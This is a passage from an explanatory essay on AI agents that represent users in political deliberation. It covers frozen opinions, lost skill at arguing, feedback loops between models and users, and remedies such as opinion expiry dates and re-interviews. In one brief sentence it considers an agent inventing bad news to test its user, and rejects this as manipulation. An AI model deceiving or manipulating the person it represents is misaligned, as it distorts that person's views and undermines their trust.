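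Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. The evidence also concerns what people wrote about rather than what they believed, so users could raise fewer subjects and still disagree about them as much as before.

Work in 2026 has extended the theory more than the evidence about people. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the same researchers, studies a user who plays down disappointing results from an option they already favour. Such a user can stay with a worse option forever. The paper also proves that, for a simpler bias that doesn't depend on what the user expects, an observer who sees only the user's choices can't distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one in different circumstances. An observer who makes the favoured option fail several times in a row can sometimes expose the first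 kind of bias, because only an unbiased user gives up on the option.

Maria's agent has a similar problem if all it sees is that she keeps approving its votes. It could learn more by showing her a strong objection, but if she kept her view, it couldn't conclude that she was biased, since she may have a good answer. It also shouldn't invent bad news about the ban to test her, because that would be manipulation.

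Other studies suggest that people's own contributions help preserve variety. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that a population's output becomes more alike as more people adopt AI, but this effect is weaker when person and AI both contribute. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), much of the variety that writers recovered came from their own edits. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports that many agents on Moltbook become repetitive, but some stay original, and their originality is linked to how broad and distinctive their owners' contributions are. If political opinions work the same way, Maria's corrections help keep public debate varied as well as keeping her agent accurate.

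### Losing practice

Low and Duys worry that people who send agents to argue for them will slowly lose the ability to argue for themselves. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares this with ordinary representative government, where citizens can safely delegate lawmaking as long as enough of them can still understand, criticise and replace their representatives. Maria would need some of the same abilities to notice that her agent's reasons no longer persuade her.

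*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes how such a decline could reinforce itself. People who use AI more practise less, and as their skill falls they have more reason to use AI. A population can then settle into either high skill with little AI use or low skill with heavy use. If people keep enough skill while working with AI, the low-skill trap disappears.

The model also contains a trade-off. If individuals often switch between using AI and working alone, their skills stay similar, but the population as a whole remains at risk of the trap. If some people always use AI and others never do, the collective risk is smaller, but skill becomes concentrated in one part of the population. If people divided political deliberation this way, the professor might still be able to argue about the ban while the night-shift worker could only send an agent.

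All this is untested for AI representatives. Nobody seems to have measured whether people deliberate worse after an AI has represented them for a year.

### When staying the same isn't freezing

People often keep their views without any help from AI. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that developers should pay attention to how AI changes people's preferences over time, but it also reviews research showing that basic values last a long time and that societies change partly because younger generations replace older ones. Even the opinions that changed in Dallas had mostly moved back ten months later. If Maria still supports the ban in two years, that alone is not evidence that her agent froze her views.

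Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Testing whether an AI representative freezes people's views requires the same comparison. Researchers could randomly give some people representatives and others none, ask both groups for their opinions at the start and again a year later, and see whether fewer of those with representatives had changed their minds.

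A person can also choose stability. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A reminder of her first request would help her keep her commitment, but an assistant she could never overrule would hold her to it against her will. Maria might similarly want her agent to remind her in an election year why she decided to support the ban.

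Being represented may even prompt people to reconsider their views. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, participants changed their own budgets almost as much when an agent spoke for them as when they spoke themselves. Low and colleagues suggest that a user who reads the group's final statement may reconsider, although they can't tell whether a later change came from the statement, something else the user read, or the passage of time.

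A report could also have the opposite effect. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure before. If that also happens when an agent chooses on someone's behalf, telling Maria "I voted for the ban" could strengthen an opinion she barely held.

### Remedies

| Remedy | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Letting users correct the agent | Habermolt allows it, but few people do it |
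| A weekly email about a risky action | Habermolt sends one, with no published comparison against users who didn't get it |
| Marking memories as out of date or unknown | Chao and colleagues found large gains in accuracy |
| Expiry dates for opinions | Apparently untested |
| Scheduled re-interviews | Apparently untested for AI representatives |
| Reports of the best opposing argument | Apparently untested for AI representatives |
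| Training models to discount recycled opinions | Tested in simulation |

An expiry date would stop an agent from using an opinion after a certain time unless the person confirmed it. The right period depends on how quickly opinions change. If the chance that Maria changes her mind in any month is *h*, the chance that she hasn't done so after *t* months is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Suppose this second chance must stay at or above 80%. The agent could then wait 11 months before asking again if *h* is 2%, as it might be for the ban, but only two months if *h* is 10%, as it might be for an obscure point of local finance. These rates are invented, and researchers would have to estimate real ones by asking people the same questions repeatedly.

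The agent also needs a rule for when Maria doesn't reply. If it abstains, busy people will go unrepresented more often than others. If it keeps using the old opinion, the expiry date has no effect. A compromise would be to let it vote on an expired opinion only when nothing in its record suggests she has changed her mind, and to have it tell her that it did so.

Scheduled re-interviews would catch changes that Maria never mentions. The agent should ask for her view before showing her the old one, since people may agree with whatever they see. But as Bob's case shows, an interview can't undo influence that has already changed her mind. To undo it, she would need to hear from someone other than her agent.

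Maria's agent could make up for some of what she misses by staying away if it sent her the best opposing argument. Agents on Habermolt can already read every opinion in a deliberation, so hers could send her the strongest objection from another participant's agent, in the original words. It should send objections both to her current view and to the view it predicts she would reach after deliberation. Otherwise the reports would push her towards the view it predicts.

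Individual users cannot correct the feedback between models and users on their own. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In simulated loops, drift and two other measures of error fell by 65% to 77% on average for Qwen models and by 79% to 91% for Phi models. To use this method in practice, developers would have to know which opinions came from people and which from agents. A platform could help by labelling each opinion as written from memory, given in an interview or confirmed by the person.

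To address lost practice, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes making AI help optional and adding deliberate friction, so that people have to engage before they reach an AI's conclusion. *Agora* (2026) lets users practise finding consensus with AI personas based on real people's voices. Maria's agent could more simply ask her to write a sentence or two about why she holds a view before it tells her what it has on file. If she can't think of a reason, she may want to look at the question again before the next vote.
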